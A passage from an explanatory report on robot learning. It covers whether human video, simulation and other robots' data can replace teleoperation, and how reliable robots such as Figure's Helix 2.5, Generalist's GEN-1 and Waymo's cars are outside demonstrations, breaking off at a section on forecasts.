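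Generalist could find out whether there was a jump by running the one-demonstration test on versions of GEN-1.5 saved at different points in its eight months of pretraining. The test should give partial credit as well as count finished tasks. If both scores stayed near zero and then rose steeply at the same point, that would be good evidence of an abrupt change. If partial credit rose steadily from the start, the ability would have grown gradually. Longer tasks need a separate test in which nobody helps the robot and only finished tasks count, because Skild's 66% doesn't show how many of its ten-minute tasks a robot could complete alone.

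## Whether video, simulation and other robots' data can fill the gap

Generalist pretrained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, on recordings of people wearing cheap devices, without any robot data. Other developers are also looking for substitutes for teleoperation, including video of people at work, recordings from other kinds of robot, simulated practice and artificially generated video. These all cost less than recording the robot, but each lacks some of the information in robot recordings. If they can still replace most robot data, Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years matters much less.

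### From a person's hand to a robot's gripper

A video of someone tidying a spice rack doesn't contain the movement data that behavioural cloning needs, so software has to recover it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Physical Intelligence's method. A person does the task wearing a head-mounted camera. Software works out how the camera moved through the room, then estimates where 17 points on each hand were relative to the camera. Combining the two gives the hand's path through the room. For example, if the head moves 10 centimetres forward while the hand goes from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of the camera, the hand has moved 15 centimetres forward.

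The team then treats the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a robot's gripper. Six numbers give the position and tilt of this imaginary gripper, as they do for the end of a robot arm. The software measures each movement from wherever the hand is, so the person and the robot don't have to start in the same place. It doesn't estimate how far the hand is open, because that is hard to see while the hand is holding something. The model therefore has to learn from robot data when to close its gripper.

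Special equipment can track hands more precisely. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose calibrated cameras follow every finger joint as the wearer works. They recorded 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces.

Robots with fingers need this detail. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes any hand, human or robot, by the position and orientation of its wrist and five fingertips. Each of these six points takes nine numbers, so two hands take 108. The fingertip numbers are relative to the wrist, so reaching across a table doesn't register as a finger movement. Another network then converts the fingertip positions into joint angles for a particular robot hand. Neither team's method recovers force or touch.

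Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something from video that was missing from its own data. They filmed three to five hours of each task, then fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on an equal mix of this video and robot recordings of a similar task.

| Task | What only the film showed | Score with robot data only | Score with film added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
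| Tidying a dresser | a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new kinds of object | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores count finished tasks, and the other two count correctly placed items. In the egg task, the robot could already pack eggs, but without the film it put them in the two cartons more or less at random. It learned the rule for sorting them from the people in the film.

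But the team shot the spice-rack film in the same kitchen where it later tested the robot. A customer might agree to film their kitchen for three hours, but a robot that needs such footage can't start work right away in a new kitchen.

The human video also helped only after π0.5 had been pretrained on robot data covering a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robot bodies. With narrow pretraining, the model represented human hands and robot grippers separately, and these representations overlapped more as the robot data became more varied. In this study, human video made existing robot data more useful but couldn't have replaced it.

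### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a much larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which had supplied training data, and tested its humanoids there on three chores: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, and making a bed.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the evaluation rules from Figure's write-up. The main results included no partial credit. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the evaluation was also blind.

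Figure compared two versions of its model that had the same design and the same training data for each chore. One started from random weights, while the other, Helix 2.5, had been pretrained on Index, the collection of videos that people film for Figure through its app.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
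| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

박 points out that Figure's text gives the first total as 9%, though 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. With either percentage, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Figure calls the result zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new to the robot. The company had trained it on each chore with data from other places, and used a separate version of the model for each chore. The test therefore shows that a robot can do a familiar chore in a new home, but not that it can do a new chore. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) adds that the homes in the video look rather like 30 well-lit show flats.

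Counting only finished chores makes the improvement look larger than counting each toy or towel would. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with each of 14 toys, and failures are independent, it needs a success rate of about 94% per toy to finish 40% of attempts, and about 81% to finish 5%. For the four towels, the equivalent rates are 89% and 54% per towel. Pretraining on human video would then have removed about two thirds of the failures with toys and three quarters of those with towels, which is still a big improvement.

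A more serious limitation is that the baseline had no pretraining. Most developers start from a model already trained on web images and text, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02. The comparison shows that human video is much better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than web data or the same money spent on robot data. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 helps a little. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at a single site where Figure had collected training data, and that it needed half as much data for the chore.

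Index also includes people doing the chores in the test. Figure says that none of the test tasks made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. Even a share that small can be a lot of video. At the rate of 43,200 hours a day mentioned earlier, 1.9% of one day's uploads is about 820 hours before filtering. This overlap isn't cheating, because the dataset is meant for learning from people doing chores such as folding towels, but the robot might do worse at chores that people rarely film.

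Figure's comparison is good evidence that human video improved a robot's ability to carry a skill into a new home. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems himself, wrote on X that the numbers prove imitation learning doesn't generalise. By generalising he means working in a new place every time, and a robot that fails 44% of the time doesn't meet that standard. But his standard combines transfer and reliability, which are better judged separately because a robot can carry a skill into a new home and still be too unreliable to leave alone there.

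### Whether more video keeps helping

Figure also pretrained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, keeping the model size and chore data fixed. According to 极客公园, the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. A curve fitted to the first three models predicted the fourth one's error to within 0.54% of the total range, though this was only one doubling beyond the fitted data. Figure measured success in homes only with and without Index, so the experiment doesn't show how much twice as much video would improve the robot's success at chores.

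NVIDIA's *EgoScale* found a similar pattern with more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) describes the result as a log-linear law relating the amount of video to robot performance. Under such a law, going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours improves performance as much as going from 200 to 2,000. *EgoScale* also reports that the gains extended to robot hands with many joints.

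Yuan and colleagues' experiment gave more mixed results. Cleaning reduced their raw video from about 18,000 hours to 1,848, which shows that raw totals can greatly overstate the amount of usable data. They then trained models on between 1% and 100% of the cleaned video. The amount of robot data was the same for every model and made up a quarter of the training samples, so any improvement had to come from the human video.

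A hundred times more video cut the error in wrist position of Yuan and colleagues' VLA by 20% on recordings from a physical two-handed robot and by 15% in simulated kitchens. But errors in turning the wrist and placing the fingertips showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the hand positions recovered from video hide small movements. A 5-millimetre tracking error, for example, is only 2.5% of a 20-centimetre reach but half of a 1-centimetre finger movement. Human and robot fingers also need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

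The model's success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% after further training on robot data. With 240 trials per model, that is 13 more successes, which could easily be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, which reports better finger control from human video. NVIDIA used about eleven times as much video for *EgoScale*, so finger control may need more of it. The two teams also used different models, robots and tests. Neither result is settled on this evidence alone. Measuring fingertip error at 20,000 hours of human video, with robot data held fixed, would help decide between them.

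The choice of video mattered much more than the amount. When Yuan and colleagues used only EgoDex as their human video, the error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as with a similar amount of video from several sources, though they caution that differences in robot data contributed to this gap. The benefit of using several sources fits the earlier finding that a thousand hours of data are more useful when they come from new places. Splitting the video into complete actions and describing each one in detail also worked better than using uncut recordings or two-word labels.

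Human video has gone furthest in teaching robots where to walk. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned to navigate cluttered homes on commands such as "go to the fridge", using only first-person video of people. The same model also controls the robot's hands, but for navigation it outputs only walking direction and speed. These are much the same for a person and a humanoid, so a person's route around a sofa is useful to a robot even if their feet are different. Figure gives no success rate, but the result fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that large movements transfer best.

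### Data from other robots and the web

Data from one robot can also help train a robot with a different body. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings from the type of wheeled, two-armed robot it wanted to send into new homes. It added data from stationary robots in many other homes, data from a variety of robots in the earlier π0 training set, and images and text from the web.

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence left out one source of training data at a time. The tests included putting away dishes and moving named objects into a drawer. The table shows the average share of steps completed, first in conditions close to the training data and then with unfamiliar kinds of object.

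| Training data | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without the varied robots from π0 | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns come from different tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within each column. Web data made almost no difference in familiar conditions but helped a lot with new objects. This fits the idea that a robot can learn what objects are from web data and how to move them from other robots' data.

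Data from the stationary robots was the most valuable, even though those robots couldn't drive around. They had worked in many homes, which suggests that variety of places mattered more than having the right body. Shi and colleagues similarly found that variety in robot bodies wasn't essential. But leaving out a source also shrinks the training set, so the comparison can't separate the particular value of the stationary robots' data from the benefit of having more data.

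Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well in the test homes as a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. This is encouraging because a company could collect data in 100 homes in a few months, but not in every customer's kitchen. The robot only had to tidy up, though, and Physical Intelligence says it wasn't trying to teach new skills or high dexterity.

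Handheld grippers are another source of data. *RDT2* trained a model on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations collected with such a device, aiming to control different robot arms without new training for each one. But such data limit the robot to what two rigid jaws can do.

### Why simulation suits walking better than laundry

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the things around it move. Practice in a simulator needs only computing time, and falls don't break anything. But no simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may depend on the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor never lets a foot slip, the robot may learn a way of walking that fails on a slippery floor.

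Engineers deal with the differences between simulated and real physics through domain randomisation. They run many copies of a simulation, each with slightly different physics, such as a more slippery floor, a heavier arm, a weaker motor or a longer delay before the motors respond. A policy that works in all the copies can't depend on the exact values in any of them. If the physics varies widely enough across the copies, the real robot's behaviour falls within the range the policy has already handled.

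Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot controlled by three networks. The slowest interprets instructions, and a faster one turns camera images and touch readings into target joint positions 200 times a second. The third, System 0, keeps the robot balanced as it moves toward those targets, adjusting the motors 1,000 times a second.

Figure started with over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, which it converted to fit the robot's joints. System 0 trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with randomised physics, where it learned to reproduce these movements without falling over. It then worked directly on physical robots and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

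If each of those environments ran at the speed of real life, together they would produce 200,000 hours of practice every hour and pass Goldberg's 877 million hours in about six months. Figure would still not have closed the data gap, because all those hours are about staying upright, and the total means very little without knowing what the robot practised.

Balance is unusually well suited to simulation. The manufacturer knows the length and weight of every part of the robot, and the main contacts are between two feet and a hard floor. System 0 uses only the state of the joints and the motion of the body, not cameras, so the simulated world doesn't have to look real. A walking robot can also often cope with uncertainty by being careful, for instance by taking shorter steps.

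Careful movement helps less with hands. In the earlier example of fastening a button, each fingertip had to press with more than 1 newton if the coefficient of friction was 0.5. If engineers randomise the coefficient down to 0.1, a policy that can't tell how slippery the button is must always press with more than 5 newtons. That would hold any button in the range, but the same approach would crush a raspberry. The robot needs to sense the friction and adjust its force, so engineers have to simulate touch as well as buttons.

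Cloth has no joints, so a simulator has to represent it as a grid of points. A 50-by-50 grid for a towel has 2,500 points and 7,500 coordinates, while the whole robot has a few dozen joints. How the towel folds also depends on its thickness, weave and dampness. Liquids are similarly hard to simulate because they can split, splash and stick to the sides of a glass.

Tight contact causes a different problem. Many simulators let solid objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, as if a spring lay between them. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a force of 10 newtons produces an overlap of 1 millimetre. This hardly matters when a foot meets the floor, but if a plug has only a tenth of a millimetre of clearance in its socket, the simulated plug can pass through the edge, and the robot learns a movement that would jam in reality. Engineers can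 make the spring stiffer, but the simulation then needs much smaller time steps to stay stable.

Figure's Helix 02 shows how companies combine simulation with robot data. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions. It learned to balance in simulation. According to 极客公园, it learned the hand movements from robot data that Figure had collected in the places where the robot would work.

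Simulation has had some success in teaching robots to handle objects, but mostly in easier cases, such as the parcels and boxes that Ambi's robots handle. GEN-1.5 could follow some simulated demonstrations, but only after learning about real contact from recordings of people.

### Generated practice

Developers can also train a world model to predict what will happen next, instead of writing down the physics. Many world models produce video. In one approach, developers take a model trained on large amounts of video and fine-tune it on footage of their robot. They then give it a picture of the robot in front of a table and an instruction such as "pour the water", and it generates a video of the robot doing so.

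Like human video, the generated video comes without data on the robot's movements. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, estimates the movement that would lead from one frame to the next. Developers can train it on ordinary robot recordings, which include the actual movements. They then add the generated frames and the estimated movements to the training data as if somebody had teleoperated the robot.

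Generated video can contain false physics because a video model learns what scenes usually look like and doesn't calculate forces. A cup might rise before the fingers have closed around it, or a towel might pass through the edge of a table. The inverse dynamics model will still assign a movement to those frames, and from the cup example the policy will learn to lift the robot's hand too early. Filtering can remove obvious errors, such as a vanishing cup, but a grip that looks right and is too weak to hold the cup is much harder to spot, because grip force is barely visible even in real video.

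Software can also generate practice from real demonstrations. NVIDIA offers developers a workflow, Isaac GR00T, that turns a small number of human demonstrations into very large numbers of synthetic movement sequences. In the simplest version, software moves a simulated cup 10 centimetres to the left, shifts the recorded path by the same amount, and keeps the result if the robot still picks up the cup. This covers more positions with little extra human effort. But a thousand variations on one demonstration still contain only one way of picking up a cup, so they add much less variety than a thousand separate demonstrations would.

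World models can also help while the robot is working. When π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar arms, it used generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A bad prediction is probably less harmful here than in training data, because the robot soon looks at the real scene again.

World-action models learn to predict video and movements together. Yuan and colleagues compared one with their VLA, using the same human video and robot data for both. The world-action model generally made smaller errors in wrist position, particularly when there was little human video, perhaps because its video pretraining had already taught it something about how hands and objects move. However, the VLA gained more from each increase in human video, and the two models' final success rates on the simulated tasks, 45.4% and 43.8%, differed by only four successes in 240 trials.

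The world-action model improved with more human video when it was built on a 14-billion-weight video model, but struggled to improve when built on a different, less capable one with 5 billion weights. The VLA gained about as much with 4 billion weights as with 8 billion. Yuan and colleagues think that predicting every pixel forces a model to represent the difference between a human hand and a robot one, while a VLA can discard that difference and represent mainly the movement. If so, better video models should make world-action models more useful, but predicting pixels may also limit how much they learn from human video.

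### How much robot data these systems still used

No system described here learned to handle objects well in the real world from substitute data alone. The table shows what each one still needed from robots.

| System | Main substitute | Robot data still used |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation in Figure's Helix | first-person video | none |
| Helix 02's balance controller | simulation and 1,000 hours of human movement | none |
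| π0.5 | other robots and the web | about 400 hours on the target type of robot |
| π0.5 with human film | 3 to 5 hours of film per task | all of π0.5's robot data, plus recordings of similar tasks |
| Yuan and colleagues' models | 1,848 hours of human video | 273 hours from a physical robot and 81 from a simulated one |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers | over 7,200 hours |

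Helix 2.5 is harder to compare because the known figure for its data use is relative. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Helix 2.5 used half as much data for each chore as a comparable Helix 02 behaviour.

The two skills learned without robot data are navigating and staying upright. The other systems, which also have to control hands, used hundreds or thousands of hours of robot data, still far less than 100,000 years. Ten robots, each recording three hours a day, could collect π0.5's 400 hours in about two weeks.

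For a robot that tidies rooms, the shortage of data from its own body no longer looks like the main obstacle, because a company can get most of the variety from people and other robots and record the rest itself. The shortage is more serious for work that depends on fingers and contact, such as fastening a button or inserting a plug. Human video misses much of what the fingers do, simulators model contact inaccurately, and generated video can look convincing even when the contact is wrong. Gloves and grippers that record touch are a more promising source of data for these tasks, but the largest collection so far is about 5,000 hours.

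## How reliable robots are outside demonstrations

Figure's Helix 2.5 could do familiar chores in homes it had never seen, but it failed 44% of the time. How often a robot can fail and still work unattended depends on the job, so a robot reliable enough to fold towels may be far too unreliable to carry hot oil. Suppose a robot saves its owner 50 cents each time it finishes a task. If each failure costs $5 to put right, the robot breaks even at ten successes per failure. If each failure costs $500, it needs 1,000.

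Rare situations make high success rates hard to reach. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual situations that a laundry robot can't handle, such as a ring caught in a sleeve or a cat asleep in the basket, and each comes up once in 100,000 attempts. Together they cause 1% of attempts to fail. A test of 300 attempts would reveal about three of these situations, and fixing those three would leave the other 997.

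Videos can also hide how much people help. *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes cleaning robots from Loki Robotics that worked in offices and on campuses for over six months. Loki said many unusual cases required a remote operator. In videos of the cooking robot Zippy, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026) proposes judging humanoids more strictly, by whether customers keep paying for useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain".

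A robot business can do well even if its robots need some human help. If each robot needs a person 5% of the time, one operator can look after at most 20 robots, and in practice somewhat fewer because some calls for help will coincide. If each robot needs a person half the time, one operator can look after two at most, and the robots save much less labour.

### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks, counting only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. That excludes most industrial robots, which follow scripts. For each task, they examined the best-performing robot's reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, operating limits, and ability to handle new objects and places. They then rated each task on a five-level scale.

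| Level | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture | cooking simple meals | none |
| Significant limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | none |
| Validated in the lab | handling packages on a conveyor belt | folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | none |
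| Pilot deployment | none | none | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | picking and placing varied items | none | underwater inspection |

Robots were much more reliable at navigation than at handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Companies used robots to handle objects in production only where they could arrange the workplace around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets, but it works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

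How reliably robots handle laundry depends heavily on the items. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Dyna Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The roughly 2,000 failures are tolerable in a laundry where somebody can refold the towels. Rivière and Denain still rated laundry as validated only in the lab, because a household robot would have to fold much more varied clothing.

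They identify transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck, and consider speed less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The argument about speed is only partly convincing. In 20 hours, a robot can match a person's eight-hour shift if it is no more than 2.5 times slower, but Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower. Figure's package-handling humanoid was about four times slower than a worker in an hour-long demonstration, so in 20 hours it would do about five hours of human work. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

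The ratings depend heavily on companies' own videos and claims. They also depend on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Cooking, for instance, included learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the package robot only had to replace a worker at one position. The table is therefore a better guide to what robots could do in early 2026 than to which tasks are inherently hardest.

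### Evidence from workplaces and contests

Figure's test in 30 homes has since given stronger evidence of transfer. News from workplaces mostly covers how much work robots have done, and rarely how often they failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an earlier Figure humanoid that spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. These totals are good evidence of endurance, but they don't include how many parts the robot misplaced or how often an employee stepped in.

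Agility's humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (New Market Pitch, 2026). That GXO pays for Digit is some evidence that the robot is useful, since GXO can see failures that outsiders can't.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes companies that adapt its models to their own machines. In Utah, a wheel loader with nobody inside scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job. Another company got a robot to smooth the edges of metal parts after four days of work with the model. Developers test a robot, see where it fails and collect data on those failures, much as Goldberg recommends. Most of the robots relied on a model running in the cloud, and some had network trouble, which a laboratory test could easily miss. Physical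 Intelligence gives no success rates for any of these jobs.

Companies have less control over contests than over their own demonstrations. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, robots in the office event had 20 minutes to complete a series of jobs in order, without skipping any. Several teams that had said they would compete without human control failed outright and missed the final, according to 凤凰网科技's *真高手不打低端局* (2026), which is otherwise very favourable to the winner. In June, a contest on real industrial tasks drew 48 teams, and only one earned full marks on a physical robot, according to Zhidongxi's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026).

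Independent testing is still rare, partly because it is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the blog itcanthink, points out that somebody has to buy the robots and put the objects back after every attempt. At RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models. The post reports that some teams signed up as evaluators and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could skew the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one way to make a test harder to game. Language models practise each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid and are then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

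### What GEN-1's long runs prove

In April 2026 Generalist announced that GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99%, up from 64% for GEN-0. These averages match the results on the three tasks for which it published comparisons: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0's success rates on them were 50%, 81% and 62%, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19%. Generalist used only about an hour of robot data for each task, while π0 had needed at least five hours even for its simplest tasks. This is a big improvement, but Generalist doesn't say how many trials the 99% figures are based on. If it had counted 99 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 95%.

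The company also published long runs without human intervention. Such a run sets a lower limit on the robot's likely success rate. If the robot succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of folding 86 shirts in a row is p⁸⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/86) ≈ 0.966

A robot with a success rate below 96.6% would therefore manage such a run less than 5% of the time, so 96.6% is the 95% lower bound. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of attempts to get the highest plausible failure rate, gives almost the same lower bound, 96.5%. The table applies the exact formula to Generalist's runs, assuming that every repetition succeeded.

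| Task | Repetitions in a row | 95% lower bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% |
| Packing phones | over 100 | 97.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | over 200 | 98.5% |
| Packing blocks | over 1,800 | 99.8% |

Generalist's sixth robot sorted car parts into kits for over an hour, but the company doesn't give a count. Establishing a 99% success rate from an unbroken run takes 299 successes, and establishing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Only the block-packing run is long enough to establish 99%.

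The bounds also assume that Generalist didn't pick its best runs. A robot with a 97% success rate has about a 7% chance of folding 86 shirts in a row. A company that filmed 20 such sessions would have a 78% chance of getting at least one perfect run to publish. Generalist doesn't say how many sessions it recorded.

A robot can also fail during a run that needs no human intervention. According to Rivière and Denain, Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, but its success rate was 99.4%, which means about five napkins went wrong. A robot that can abandon a failed fold and continue is useful, but counting only interventions would overstate its reliability.

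Even a true success rate of 99% may not be enough to leave a robot unattended. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at full speed it would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail on about three. That hardly matters if the failed boxes fall into a bin, but if each one jams the line, somebody has to come about every 20 minutes. 86 successes with one set of shirts at one table are also weak evidence of how well a robot would handle other shirts in another room.

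GEN-1 can sometimes recover from surprises, for example by using its other hand to get a better grip on a slipping washer. Generalist considers this ability important for reliability but warns that a robot that improvises may do something its owner doesn't want. A long run of similar tasks provides few chances to find out whether it will.

### Short tasks and whole chores

Simulated tests can involve far more attempts. Stanford HAI's report gives very different results for two of them. On RLBench, a set of 18 tasks such as stacking objects, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the best team in the 2025 challenge completed 12.4% of tasks. The difference mainly reflects the length and variety of the tasks. It doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality, because both tests run in simulation.

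RLBench tasks are short and take place in a controlled setting. BEHAVIOR tasks come from surveys of what people want robots to do at home, and they require a robot to move between rooms, use both arms and complete many steps in order. Human demonstrations in the 2025 challenge lasted 6.6 minutes on average. If a chore consisted of RLBench-like steps, each with an 89.4% chance of success, and the robot couldn't recover from a failure, the completion rate would fall to 12.4% after about 19 steps.

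BEHAVIOR scores have risen quickly since then. The 2026 challenge had tighter time limits, 100 tasks instead of 50, and scenes from seven homes instead of three. A team from Huawei's Noah laboratory won, according to NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026). He, Ye and colleagues came second with a world-action model that completed 41.2% of attempts on the private test (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026).

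| Entry | Test | Tasks completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | private, 50 tasks | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | private, 100 tasks | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| A²-MEAS, 2026 | private, 100 tasks | 32.1% | 0.498 |
| A²-MEAS, 2026 | public, 100 tasks | 45.4% | 0.641 |
| 2025 winner's new entry, 2026 | public, 100 tasks | 27.3% | 0.446 |

The new tasks don't explain the rise, because the completion rate also rose on the 50 tasks from 2025. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the paper that describes A²-MEAS, reports that the system completed 41.4% of attempts at those tasks on the public test, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner.

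But that system did much worse on the private test. The paper attributes the drop to a memory limit, which forced the team to replace the model that supervises the robot with a much smaller one. That probably isn't the main reason, because the score of the team's entry without a supervising model also fell, from 40.6% on the public test to 31% on the private one. Developers can adjust a system to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private scores are better evidence of reliability.

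Success also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the public test, A²-MEAS cooked hot dogs in all ten attempts but failed every time at making a pizza. It earned 84% of the credit on average for storing food but finished the task once in ten attempts. Eleven tasks had perfect scores, but ten successes in ten attempts give a lower confidence bound of only 74% on the true success rate, so some of those tasks may be less reliable than they look.

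The same system averaged 95% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of 50 short two-armed tasks. Without the supervising model, its movement policy succeeded 58% of the time on 12 real tabletop tasks, after training on 200 recordings per task. Ilia Larchenko, who led the team that won BEHAVIOR in 2025, got similarly mixed results. His *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) reports 99.3% success on short simulated tasks. The organisers measured this on 1,000 unpublished starting positions per task. His team's household entry that year scored 27.3%.

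Recovering from failures seems to be a large part of completing long tasks. In the A²-MEAS tests on a physical coffee-making robot, trying again after a missed grasp rarely worked. The robot completed one step in 14 of 100 retries and another in 8. With a small added network that took the history of the failure into account, it completed them in 94 and 82. The earlier calculation of how much retries help assumed that a second attempt was as likely to work as the first, but these results suggest that a robot often repeats its mistake unless something changes.

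General AI models can provide some of that change. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reported that π0.5 alone succeeded 7% of the time on five BEHAVIOR tasks, while a system that used AI agents to direct learned skills reached 37%. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of 14 tasks that their own model did badly on, and the average score rose from 0.108 to 0.639. However, a typical attempt cost tens of dollars and took 17 times as long as the simulated events, which is far too slow for cooking on a real stove.

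### Driverless cars as a precedent

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of robots going from demonstrations to working unsupervised in public. In 2005, a driverless car from Stanford University won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened rides with no driver to the general public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Large-scale use took longer still. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's paid trips in California grew from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025.

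Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, by Waymo's own analysis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports these figures and quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who points out that remote staff still help when the cars have problems. He also notes that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may not reflect how today's cars perform. Older results for robot models that developers retrain every few months may likewise not reflect how the current versions perform.

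Despite that record, the cars have had trouble with unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed. But similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and the cars kept entering construction zones after the company made corrections.

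Household robots will probably follow a similar path, because they too will work around people who haven't agreed to take part in a test, and will meet unusual situations one at a time over years. They also have far less experience than Waymo's cars. If those cars averaged 20 miles an hour, their 270 million miles took about 13.5 million hours, more than 10,000 times as long as Figure's humanoid ran at BMW.

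Handling objects is also harder than driving in some ways. Driving is a single task that mostly consists of avoiding contact, and a car only has to control its steering and speed. A household robot has to control a dozen or more joints and do thousands of tasks, almost all of which involve touching things. Kitchens also vary from home to home, whereas roads have lane markings and shared rules.

Other differences favour robots. A car has to be very safe before a company can remove the driver, but a towel-folding robot can earn money while it still makes mistakes. A robot arm on a fixed base can usually stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, while a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger. Waymo also did much of its early work before developers had pretrained vision-language models to build on, so the 15 years between the desert race and its public service may overstate how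 long a comparable problem would take today.

The precedent therefore applies best to robots that could seriously hurt someone, such as one that cooks in a home with small children. It is a poor guide to robots in warehouses and laundries. Ambi has paying customers even though its machines drop a few parcels an hour, but a taxi that made serious mistakes that often would not get a licence.

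## When forecasters expect general-purpose robots

People who predict when general-purpose robots will "arrive" often don't specify whether they mean when a model first shows broad ability, when robots do the work unattended, or when robots become common. Robots will probably reach these stages in that order, and many years could separate them. Self-driving cars have followed a similar path. Waymo's cars could drive themselves years before they carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, and most cities still don't have them.

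### Forecasts from people in the industry

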